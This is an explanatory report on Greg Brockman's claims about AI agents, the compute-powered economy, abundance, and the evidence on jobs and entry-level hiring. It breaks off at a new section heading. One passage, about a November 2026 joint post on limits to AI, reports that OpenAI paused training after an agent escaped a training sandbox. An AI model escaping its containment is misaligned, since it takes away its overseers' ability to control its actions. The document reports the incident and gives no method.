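# Greg Brockman on AI, Work and Economic Abundance

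## Who is Greg Brockman, and what does he say AI will do to the economy?

Greg Brockman is a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In interviews and posts, most of them from 2025 and 2026, he has argued that AI will soon do most of the work people now do on a computer, and that economic growth will then depend on how much computing power is available to run AI.

Brockman grew up in North Dakota, briefly attended Harvard and then MIT, and dropped out in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, where he was the fourth employee and the first chief technology officer. He left in 2015 and started OpenAI with Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and others. According to Goldman's *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (2025), his future at the company looked uncertain in 2024, when he took a sabbatical of about three months. A year later he was running its data-center build-out,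 to which OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion on revenue of about $13 billion a year. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026), which draws on Forbes, says he is now in charge of products as well as computing infrastructure. In August 2026, Brockman told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at OpenAI was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

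Brockman has a large financial interest in being right. In May 2026 he testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused him and Altman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit origins. The jury rejected the suit because Musk had filed it too late. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman valued his OpenAI stake at almost $30 billion in his testimony. He had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Forbes gave a lower figure in September. Park's *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (2026) put his whole fortune at $25.5 billion, nearly all of it from a stake of just under 3% in OpenAI. Each $100 billion increase in the company's valuation therefore adds about $3 billion to his wealth, and that month investors were discussing a valuation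 of $1.2 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

Brockman's stake doesn't make his forecasts false. His conviction that AI would need enormous amounts of hardware goes back at least to 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit and its internal projections first reached $10 billion. In a journal entry from the same year, which Musk's lawyer confronted him with, he wondered what would get him to $1 billion. But his word alone should count for less on things only insiders can see, such as how good the next model is. He has also given money to a political fund that backs candidates who favor lighter AI regulation, though Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that he has no plans to give it a second $25 million.

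### The compute-powered economy

Brockman's argument uses four terms. *Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, most of which comes from chips called GPUs. An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little step-by-step instruction. *Codex* is OpenAI's agent product, which the company built for programmers and later extended to other office work. Brockman uses *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. His definition doesn't require physical work, such as fixing a pipe, so it is narrower than the one in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

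Put together from several interviews, the argument runs like this:

1. AI models become able to do most of the work that people do on a computer.
2. People then state a goal, and agents carry it out.
3. How much gets done depends on how much compute is available to run the agents.
4. So compute drives economic growth.

Brockman's name for the result is the "compute-powered economy".

Most of his evidence is about what the models can do. In April 2026 he told the journalist Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that with the models released around December 2025, AI had gone from handling about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. His own test was to have AI build a website that had taken him months when he was learning to code. For much of 2025 this took about four hours and a series of prompts to get right, but in December it took one prompt. He also described an engineer on his team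 who does low-level systems work and had never gotten useful help from the models. The engineer now gives the AI a design document, and it writes the code, adds monitoring, measures performance and improves it.

These are anecdotes, and the 20% and 80% look like impressions, since Brockman doesn't list the tasks behind them. They also come from software, where one would expect AI to do best. As Brockman explains in the same interview, developers got very good at training models on tasks with measurable results, starting with mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer perfectly. Grading a poem is much harder, but Brockman says AI can now do the grading, given a rubric for how well a task went. If that works, the progress in code should spread to the rest of office work, but if it works badly, the jump from 20% to 80% will apply mostly to programmers.

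By September 2026 Brockman had a better argument for breadth. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that Astra, the model OpenAI was then releasing, had "crossed the threshold" in computer use, meaning that it can operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. Before that, an AI could work with a program only if someone had written a connector for it, and plenty of software offers nothing to connect to. Brockman called the new ability "almost this universal connector". He dates the idea to November 2015, and OpenAI had already tried it once, with a product called Operator. In a September 2026 podcast, summarized in 张's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman*, he conceded that Operator had been slow, inaccurate and rather painful to use, which he attributed to timing. He also conceded that mainly technical users have found out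 what Astra can do. He told Stratechery that companies still need guardrails, oversight and a record of what the agents did.

His statements about AGI changed over the same period. In November 2025 he told Goldman, "The fundamental bet is that AGI is possible." At OpenAI's developer conference that autumn, he had described AGI as a continuous process with no single moment of arrival. In April 2026 he said he was "basically like 70-80% there", and thought it extremely clear that AGI would come within a couple of years, with uneven abilities but a high floor. In September he said "we're into the AGI era now".

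These estimates are imprecise. In April he said that where one draws the line is more a matter of "vibe" than of science, so the 70 to 80% isn't a measurement. The September remark is also less definite than it sounds, because he went on to say that the previous model, Astra, or the next one would cross *most people's* threshold for AGI, without picking one. Still, in five months his timeline moved from "within the next couple of years" to roughly now.

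Brockman publicly changed his mind about how capable models would become agents that carry out a stated goal. He had thought of Codex as a tool for coders, but by April he was saying "Codex for everyone", because the underlying technology was mostly about solving problems and hardly about code. A colleague in communications had connected it to Slack and email to sort through feedback. Someone else had used it to build a plugin for a video editor and start cutting a film into chapters. He admitted at the time that Codex was quite hard for non-developers to use. By September, according to 张, he described the adoption of agents as almost vertical since the launch of ChatGPT Work, which brings agents to ChatGPT's users. This fits his view, though growth can be almost vertical when it starts from a very low base. If he is right, people would be directing fleets of agents, which raises the question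 of whether they would get more done.

If agents do the work, output depends on compute, because doing more work means running more agents, and that takes more chips. Brockman made this claim most directly in a post. According to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output*, he believes that what a computer can do for you ultimately depends on the computing power available. The article adds that you will also need to be able to pay for it. His evidence is OpenAI's own experience. In 2025 he said that ten times the compute might not bring the company ten times the revenue, but would come close. In April 2026 he said OpenAI did not have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, which was part of the reason for dropping its Sora video generator.

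This is decent evidence about OpenAI, a company that sells the output of GPUs. It is much weaker evidence about a hospital or a building firm, where the shortage may be of nurses or planning permits, which more compute wouldn't fix. The claim holds for the whole economy only to the extent that computer work limits output, and Brockman's examples don't show whether it does. Whether compute will stay scarce is a separate dispute.

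Brockman told Kantrowitz that AI was in an early phase of "takeoff", in which it goes from a sideshow to "the main driver of economic growth". In support, he said that AI speeds up its own development, chip developers have more money to spend, and a whole economy of firms is working out how to use the models. All of this was visibly happening in 2026. But spending on chips and data centers adds to growth while it lasts, even if what they produce turns out not to be worth the money, so the boom alone can't confirm his forecast.

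### What abundance means

Abundance here means a large, widely felt increase in what people can get or achieve because AI makes it cheap. Brockman mostly describes it through examples.

Brockman returns to health most often. He told Stratechery that about 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. That figure doesn't measure how many of them got better. OpenAI is also building products for clinicians and hospitals. He talks about a friend whose doctors said his cancer was terminal and that they could do nothing more. The friend researched treatments with ChatGPT and got treated. Brockman's wife saw specialists for five years before one diagnosed a genetic condition that affects the whole body. He thinks an AI with deep knowledge of every field of medicine could make the connection that each specialist missed. He also suggests using AI to find patients for clinical trials,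 which would help the patients and get drugs through testing sooner.

His case is stronger in science. In a 2025 conversation with Stripe's Patrick Collison, he asked listeners to imagine an entire data center working on one of the seven Millennium Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics, or on a cure for a particular cancer. By September 2026 OpenAI's models had solved one of the seven by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under certain conditions. Brockman takes this as a sign that AI can produce new knowledge and that curing diseases is coming within reach. The cancer example remains a hope, and biology, unlike mathematics, requires somebody to run experiments.

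On business, Brockman said in April that "the democratization of entrepreneurship is absolutely coming." He described a company owner waking to a report of what the agents got done overnight, along with a note that one upset customer would like to talk to a real human. In the post that The Decoder quotes, he says people "turn intent into software, spreadsheets, presentations, workflows, science, and companies", and "small teams can do what used to require much larger ones". A small example comes from inside OpenAI. A month before a deadline on Jalapeño, the company's own chip, engineers let a model keep finding optimizations without stopping to study them. When they read through the results afterwards, they found that many were improvements already on their list that they would never have got to.

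Brockman also points to revenue per employee, which he says is "off the charts" at OpenAI and similar companies and expects to rise at many others. It's a weak measure of abundance because it leaves out spending on data centers. A company that spends heavily on them and employs few people will have high revenue per employee even if it loses money.

In nearly all these examples, AI makes expertise or the labor of carrying out an idea cheap. That could be worth a great deal, for instance to someone who has spent five years without a diagnosis, but it is quite different from making housing or food cheap. Brockman describes the gain in more personal than economic terms, writing that "far more people can become who they want to become". In the same post, he warns that jobs people had assumed were stable may not be.

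### What has happened and what is forecast

Brockman moves quickly between describing the present and predicting the future, sometimes within a sentence. He reports that AI already does much of the work of writing code, that agents are changing how people work inside OpenAI, that more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and that OpenAI's models have begun to make discoveries. He predicts companies run largely by agents, surprising creative leaps in every field from drug discovery to poetry, and economic growth that comes mainly from AI.

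In July 2026, Shontell (2026), in *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*, asked Brockman about OpenAI's business model. "The fundamental value delivery that we are after—we're not there yet," he said, and "the massive value creation is yet to come." The question was about one company, but if the leading seller of AI has yet to deliver most of its value, the wider economy probably hasn't received most of the benefit either.

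Brockman had explained this gap in April by saying that models can already do far more than people use them for. Even with no further progress, he said, a massive shift would follow as people caught up. This is reasonable, since most people who use these tools have probably discovered a capability late. It also makes his forecast hard to disprove, because weak economic figures in any given year can always be explained by people not having caught up yet. It would count against the forecast if agents spread through ordinary offices for several years and output barely rose.

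On November 30, 2026, Brockman and Altman published a joint post proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove their safeguards are adequate before each step up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain it. The post doesn't specify where the first limit should be. A year earlier, Brockman had told Goldman that the hard part was execution. If limits slowed progress on new models, his economic forecast could still hold because of what he says existing models can already do with spreadsheets, software and customer email, though the cures for disease would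 probably take longer.

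## What does he expect work with many agents to be like, and does it raise output?

Brockman expects people who work on computers to become managers of agents. In 2025 he advised programmers to be a manager "of not an agent, but of agents", as quoted in cto4ai's *Two from Greg Brockman*. By 2026 he was comparing the worker to the chief executive of a fleet of hundreds of thousands of agents, which pursue the worker's goals while the worker stays out of the details. "We are all moving to being these higher-level managers," he told Stratechery in September, speaking of software engineers. He said he had found the change difficult because it meant letting go of coding, which he loved.

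### What the day looks like

Most of Brockman's examples are small office jobs. A colleague on OpenAI's communications team was organizing an event, and her agent asked the guests about their dietary restrictions and drew up a seating chart. How much work is left for a person depends on what they allow the agent to do. It may only draft the emails, or it may ask before sending them. Once the user trusts it enough, it may send them and report back afterwards. Brockman told Kantrowitz in July that this trust has to be earned and that OpenAI can't simply grant it. In Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman describes an agent in a channel where staff report bugs. It bundles duplicate reports, talks to the team that has to fix the problem and replies to whoever complained.

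He expects to supervise research in much the same way. OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher, and he compares it to a junior colleague who will probably go down a useless path if left alone too long. He says someone with a vision of the result can review and redirect the work, even without the mechanical skills to do it. That last part is debatable, since many people learn to judge work by doing it.

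Brockman thinks whoever directs the agents is responsible for what they do. If your agent breaks your website and a user suffers, he told Kantrowitz in April, "It's your fault." He compares this to hiring a contractor to build a house, where you don't need to follow every detail but should know and care if something is wrong. The comparison arguably understates the problem, because a contractor has a reputation to protect and can be sued for bad work. Neither is true of an agent, so more of the checking falls on you.

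Kantrowitz also asked about Brockman's earlier remark that this way of working can make you feel you're losing touch with the problem. Brockman called it "a mixed bag". He said he hadn't meant that ignorance was desirable. A chief executive who is too far from the details, he said, gets poor results. He thinks you should step back from the mechanical parts only once you trust the system to do them well.

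It isn't certain that everyone gets to be the manager. Two OpenAI employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, in *The future of the firm*, sketch three ways for AI to enter a company. They published the essay on OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* blog on October 28, 2026, as their own view and not the company's. A detailed Korean summary, *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), sets the three side by side:

- Agents work beneath every employee. An accountant named Jace, whom they made up, no longer does the spreadsheets and has a job more like his boss's a few years ago.
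- Agents join beside human teams, under the existing managers.
- Agents sit between executives and the human staff, gathering information so that the people at the top can make more of the decisions.

Brockman describes only the first. In the third, most workers would have less to direct than they do now. The authors expect some of each, arguing from the economic literature without new data.

### Attention as the limit

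A person overseeing a fleet of 100,000 agents in a 40-hour week could give each one about a second and a half of attention, enough to notice an alarm but not to read anything. The head of a company with 100,000 employees has the same problem and solves it with layers of managers. Brockman expects agents to deal with one another while people provide "oversight and guidance", so presumably agents would do much of the managing too. The accountable person would then rely on agents to report whether other agents had done their work.

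In April, Brockman spoke to startup founders at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia. The recording, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), is subtitled "Why Human Attention Is the New Bottleneck". The idea is that once agents make execution easy, the scarce resource is a person's capacity to decide what is worth doing and whether the result is any good. This is in slight tension with the compute-powered economy, where computing power is scarce. Both can be scarce at once, but if attention runs out first, more chips won't help much.

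*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) gives a more formal reason to expect this. In older systems built from separate parts, any part might need a link to any other, so ten parts can need 45 links and a hundred can need 4,950. If agents share a standard protocol, each connects once, so a hundred agents need about a hundred connections and adding more takes much less work. But the work of checking grows with the number of tasks the agents complete, so a fleet that finishes ten times as many tasks leaves ten times as much to verify. This result comes from a theoretical model of costs, and how steeply checking grows in real companies still has to be measured.

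One solution is to have a machine check the work. OpenAI's engineers spent a month collecting chip optimizations they hadn't read, but they already knew the changes were correct because they had written the hardware design so that changes could be verified. Brockman told Stratechery that unread work is acceptable where there are enough guardrails of this kind. In 2025 he similarly advised programmers to build code from self-contained units, with good documentation and tests that run very quickly. This works well for chips and code, but it's harder to see what the equivalent test would be for a marketing plan or a legal brief, so for now somebody probably has to read those.

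Agents can also use up other people's attention. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Brockman says that many people at OpenAI connect their ChatGPT to Slack, the office chat program. Their coworkers "really don't like" it when someone's ChatGPT asks them for help, even if they would happily do the same work for the person. He takes this as a sign of how much people care about helping each other. Coworkers may also dislike these requests because an automatic message, unlike one from a person, doesn't show that anyone thought the help was worth asking for.

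### How good is his evidence?

Brockman has given two versions of his best-known figure. He told Kantrowitz that the models of December 2025 went from doing 20% of "your tasks" to 80%. At Sequoia, he used the same percentages for the share of "your code" that AI writes. The second version is narrower and more believable, because a programmer's job also includes working out what to build and dealing with whoever asked for it. He then predicted that the same shift would reach "all computer work this year". Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman* quotes him as saying of AI-written code at OpenAI that "it's hard to know what percent is not".

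At Sequoia he also told more of the story about the systems engineer who gives design documents to AI. The engineer had written one for a complicated optimization, planning to give it to his team as the next week's work. On a whim, he first gave it to the newest model and went to bed, and by morning the model had finished the work.

Brockman picked this story himself. The engineer had already done the hard thinking in the design document, and a machine can easily measure speed. His account also ends when the engineer wakes up, before anyone reviews the code. A planned schedule can be a poor baseline, too. At Stripe in the early 2010s, Brockman's team expected a connection to the credit card networks to take nine months and finished it in a 24-hour sprint without AI.

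In April he gave Kim a more useful number, saying that people report they now move "two to three times faster". That would be a very large gain if it held across a whole job. But like the rest of his evidence, it comes from inside OpenAI or from users, and nobody measured it against a comparison group. People who feel faster may be judging by the parts of their work that went well.

### A ten-hour job

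Suppose a job takes ten hours, with eight spent on execution (writing the code, filling in the spreadsheet) and two on judgment (deciding what to make and whether it is right).

| Case | Execution | Judgment | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 1× |
| Agents do the execution in half an hour | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4× |
| The same, plus an extra hour checking the agents | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.9× |
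| Execution takes no time at all | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5× |
| Execution takes half an hour and judgment takes half as long | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6.7× |

If judgment still takes two hours, the job can't become more than five times faster, however many agents you add. The part of a task you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole task can get, which programmers call Amdahl's law. Running several jobs at once doesn't remove the limit, because the same person has to spend two hours on each.

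The third row falls within the range that Brockman's users report. Agents could be doing 80% of the work in very little time, and people would still be only about three times faster if checking had become a bigger part of the job. The two claims are therefore compatible, though that doesn't prove this is what's happening.

So a lot depends on whether agents can also cut the time people spend on judgment, and Brockman has some evidence that they can. At Sequoia he described Chronicle, a tool that watches your screen and remembers what you were doing, so that you spend less time explaining things to the computer. He also told Stratechery that Astra often does worse with the detailed instructions OpenAI's staff had written for earlier models, because it finds better approaches by itself. If this continues, people will need less time to brief agents, though they will still need to look at the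 results.

### From faster work to more output

People can work faster without their company finishing much more. If a team of programmers writes three times as much code, but the people who test and approve it can handle only 1.5 times as much as before, the team will release only 1.5 times as much. The rest will wait in a queue.

Counting code changes can mislead too, because a developer can split one large change into two small ones, and a change that works may still be something nobody needed. Of Brockman's examples, the chip optimizations come closest to showing extra output, since he says the engineers would never have got to many of them by hand.

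Customers also have to want the extra output. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski suggest that if AI does 90% of your job, you might take on a goal ten times as big, but only if people still add something of value and consumers want ten times as much output. Otherwise the number of workers or their hours will fall. Demand for software may not grow that much, because people have only so much time to try new apps. They may want much more medical care than they get now, but hospitals can't provide it by writing more code.

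An agent may also be able to do most of the tasks in a project and still get the whole project wrong. For example, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time and never fixes a mistake would get seven steps in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real agents fix some of their mistakes, and Brockman's 80% was not a measured success rate. He also expects a person to step in when agents go wrong, but that person has to find the mistake first, which takes more checking.

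Agents could transform one profession and barely change national productivity, the value of what a country produces per hour worked.

If software work takes up 3% of a country's working hours, and an hour of it is worth about as much as an hour of any other work, doubling what those hours produce would raise national output per hour by 3%, once. A 30% increase in what they produce would raise it by about 0.9%. Spread over two or three years, a gain of that size would be hard to distinguish from everything else that moves the economy. If agents made a large part of the workforce two or three times as productive, the gain would be easy to see.

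### Do agents free people's time?

Brockman has said twice that the people who use agents most are working harder than ever. In April he told Kim this while also saying that they were two to three times faster. In September he told Stratechery that this was because engineers realize that if their agents aren't working, "it's just time that's lost". When an hour of your attention can start a dozen agents, taking that hour off means losing more work than it used to.

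This is fairly good evidence that agents don't automatically give people their time back, because it comes from someone with a strong incentive to say the opposite. But it is still an impression of one profession, during a year when the tools were new and exciting. Brockman doesn't present it as a problem. He expects people to find a new kind of flow state in managing agents, like the one programmers get from long stretches of coding.

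It also makes the speed claim harder to interpret. Someone who produces three times as much while working 20% longer hours is 2.5 times as productive per hour. If they are also concentrating harder, some of that gain comes from effort they may not be able to keep up.

In the August post about Slack, Brockman wrote that people want AI to "give time back". It could, but only if someone decides to produce the same amount as before and work fewer hours.

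## Does he think agents will take people's jobs, and what does the evidence show?

The other way to produce the same amount with less work is to employ fewer people. Brockman came close to discussing this several times in his September 2026 interview with Stratechery but gave no forecast of unemployment.

When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI describes AI as a tool for marketing reasons, Brockman said, "People are valuable not just because we can do tasks." He said they matter because they are human and have feelings, and that they should keep judgment, oversight and control forever. But employers mostly pay people to do tasks, so someone can matter and still not find work. His view that a person has to answer for what agents do is more relevant to jobs, since that could be paid work, but he didn't say how many people it would take.

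Brockman expects revenue per employee to rise at many companies, which could happen with or without job cuts. A company with 500 employees and $100 million in revenue takes in $200,000 per employee. It can double that figure by selling twice as much with the same staff, or by selling the same amount with 250 people.

The boom in entrepreneurship he expects would also change what companies look like. CEOInterviews.AI, a site that collects executives' interviews, quotes him as saying companies will look less like a huge number of people organized in a specific way. Presumably, many people who would have worked for a large firm will start a small one instead. Some will do well, but a new business is a much riskier source of income than a salary.

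Brockman told Kantrowitz in April that how everyone benefits from AI is "not purely something that OpenAI on our own will be able to solve." In September he listed this among the very hard questions that a machine might answer better than people can. He didn't name a remedy, such as retraining or cash payments, in either remark. None of Kantrowitz's dozen questions in July was about jobs. But Brockman had discussed the subject in April on Farnam Street's podcast, in a chapter titled "AI and Job Loss," so the other interviews are not evidence that he has no view.

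Other people close to OpenAI have been blunter. "We are really going to have to do something about this transition," Altman said in 2023, according to Fortune (2023). At the same event, the investor Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI backer, said that within ten years AI would be able to do "80% of 80%" of today's jobs, which comes to about 64% of the work. *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that some classes of jobs "will totally go away". By May 2026, he thought the "jobs apocalypse" probably wouldn't happen, according to *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* (Schneid, 2026).

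### A hundred workers

If a firm has 100 workers and agents let each of them produce twice as much, the number of workers it needs depends on how much more its customers want to buy.

| Demand for the firm's output | Workers needed |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50 |
| Rises by half | 75 |
| Doubles | 100 |
| Triples | 150 |

An optimist who expects demand to triple and a critic who expects it to rise by half can disagree about jobs even if they agree about what agents can do. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, similarly reduces the jobs debate to two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. Most of Brockman's evidence is about the first question.

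Demand would have to grow a lot. Suppose wages are half of the firm's costs, the agents cost nothing, and the firm passes on everything it saves. Its prices would fall by 25%, and customers would have to buy twice as much at that discount for the firm to keep all 100 workers. Some customers might, but few would buy twice as many tax returns. Demand can also rise because people get richer or the product gets better, and workers who leave this firm may find jobs in another industry, so the example doesn't show what happens to total employment.

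A firm that needs only 75 people doesn't have to fire anyone. If a tenth of its staff leave each year and it stops hiring, it reaches that number in under three years. The people it would have hired, many of them young, lose out, but they won't appear in any count of layoffs.

### The jobs people learn from

If small teams can now do the work of much larger ones, as Brockman says, a company can cut staff without producing less. The economist Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of about 35 did. That would be a cut of roughly 70% in an office where many people had PhDs or were working toward one.

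Furman had also been a junior staffer there under President Clinton. He tracked economic data, wrote short memos and drafted reports. He thinks AI could do 95% of that job if senior economists directed it. The rest was traveling with Joseph Stiglitz, then a senior member of the council, and running errands such as getting him a new tie after a spill.

Furman doesn't think AI could do the chair's job, which is mostly meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. In his view, the kind of work involved protects a job, whatever its rank. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions, so he thinks most of them are safer than even the more senior people at his old council.

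This is one person's judgment about an unusual office, and Furman warns that he offers almost no data. Many friends and former colleagues reacted badly when he made a similar claim in October. Still, he has done both jobs, and most forecasters haven't done the work they expect AI to take over.

He says he wouldn't be the person he is without that first job and the mentoring that came with it. The loss of such jobs is the most worrying part of the critics' case. The people Brockman expects to manage agents will need good judgment, and if people acquire it by writing the memos that agents will write, the next generation will need another way to learn. A company has little reason to provide one, since it pays for the training and a competitor can then hire the trainee. Each firm could save money by not hiring beginners, and twenty years later all of them would be short of people who can tell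 whether an agent's work is good. The problem is smaller if Brockman is right that people can direct work they couldn't do themselves.

### What payroll records show

The best evidence on beginners comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could affect. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

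Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% among the more exposed young workers and grew by about 10% among the less exposed. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed group (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier, this gap was 15%.

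Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign that they were dismissing more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, employment of the youngest software developers and customer service representatives fell while employment of older ones grew. Among home health aides, whom AI hardly affects, employment grew most for the youngest workers. The economists also found declines for young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach from a textbook, as much of Furman's work in his twenties did.

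They found that the declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with work they still do themselves. If Brockman succeeds, agents will move more occupations into the first group.

The same study is the best evidence against general job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This growth is compatible with losses among young workers because those aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the dashboard's sample. Even if the whole age group had shrunk by 11%, total employment would have fallen by only 0.8%. But more recent growth looks weaker. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by only 0.1% in the year to July 2026, against 1.1% in the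 least exposed.

### Is AI the cause?

Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, thinks beginners are struggling because firms are neither hiring nor firing much. Brynjolfsson replied to Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away," which leaves the cause open. A general hiring freeze would hurt young people first, but it doesn't explain why employment grew by 10% among young people in jobs less exposed to AI.

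The economists themselves give better reasons for doubt. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In an earlier version of the paper, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of controls, and other causes probably explain the decline before then.

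However, the pattern remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so high borrowing costs are a poor explanation. The result on education is ambiguous. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so adjusting for education may remove a rival explanation or part of AI's own effect. The economists describe their results as early signs and don't claim to have measured what AI caused. AI has probably contributed to the pattern among beginners, but nobody can yet say how much.

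### A slow change can still be a large one

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the change will be gradual, and that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He compares AI with electricity, where discovering the principles was only the first step toward an economic effect. He allows that AI that improves itself could make the comparison invalid, but says he isn't very worried about it.

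Brockman partly agrees, since he also says that people use far less of AI's capability than they could. Narayanan still expects jobs to become "radically different". *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes an interview in which he says AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely. He says people will keep the work that nobody can specify, including deciding what to do next, because it would be unwise to leave unforeseen problems to AI.

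This is a good argument against sudden mass unemployment, but it is much less reassuring for beginners. Bosses give juniors well-specified tasks because juniors can't yet handle vaguer ones. If AI takes over those tasks over ten years, entry-level jobs will disappear over the same period, and the early stages would look much like the slow fall in hiring that the Stanford economists found.

### OpenAI's own estimate

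OpenAI has tried to work out which jobs are at risk. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs, using three questions. Can AI do much of the work? Does the job still need a person for physical, legal or personal reasons? If the service gets cheaper, will people buy enough more of it to keep the workers busy? The examples below come from OpenAI's summary of the results, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

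| Group | Share of jobs | Approximate number | Examples | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 27 million | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganize, perhaps with fewer workers | 24% | 36 million | Lawyers, accountants | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 18 million | Tutors, financial advisers | 3.5% to 3.8% |
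| Less immediate change | 46% | 68 million | Electricians, roofers | 4.5% to 5.1% |

Richmond stresses that these are not forecasts of job losses. OpenAI, which published the summary under the heading "Global Affairs", sells the products in question and benefits if lawmakers conclude that the disruption is manageable. Yet the results aren't especially comforting, since employment may fall in the first two groups, which total about 62 million jobs.

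The weakest part of the method is the third question, whose answer determines whether the firm in the example needs 75 workers or 150. Richmond had OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 models estimate how much more people would buy over two to three years if an occupation's output became 10% cheaper. The models made educated guesses without any record of what customers did, and Richmond says these are no substitute for good causal evidence. For teachers, the models estimated that people would want 3% to 4.5% more, while a Wisconsin study that Richmond cites for comparison implies about 7%.

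Software developers, who matter most to Brockman's argument, are hard to classify. Richmond lists them among the occupations where demand would respond most to lower prices, which should put them in the group that grows. But OpenAI's summary gives them as a likely example of the group that reorganizes, where demand doesn't rise enough to make up for the work AI saves.

Richmond also compared what AI could do with what people were using ChatGPT for at work. In the jobs at highest risk, AI could in theory affect 90% of the time people spend on tasks, but actual use covered only about 24%. This supports Narayanan's view that adoption takes time. It also means most of the pressure on those jobs may still be to come. The figures are from the second half of 2025, mostly before the models that Brockman credits with the jump from 20% to 80%, and they leave out companies' own AI systems.

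The most reassuring figures in the table are for unemployment, which rose most in the group that AI affects least. But Richmond assigned unemployed people to a group by their last occupation, so the comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job. They are among the people whom a fall in entry-level hiring would hurt most.

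## Why does he say compute will stay scarce, and who would get the benefits?

Replacing junior staff with agents saves a company money only if the agents are cheap to run. Brockman expects the compute they need to stay scarce, however fast companies build data centers. In June 2026 he said there would never be enough compute to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. About a billion people use ChatGPT, but he said compute was already short when only 10 to 20 million people were using agents.

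Brockman called the demand for solving problems unlimited in the Sequoia recording *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*. He told Kim that every team at OpenAI has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get, and that dividing it up leads to the company's most intense internal conversations. When ChatGPT launched and his team asked how much compute to buy, he answered, "All of it."

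The number of users gives a rough idea of how long a shortage might last. If all billion ChatGPT users used agents as heavily as the 10 to 20 million do, demand would rise 50 to 100 times. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, supply would catch up in two and a half to three years. Epoch expects growth to slow, and at 2.5 times a year it would take four to five years. The shortage would last longer only if each person kept using more, which Brockman also expects.

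### Scarce at what price?

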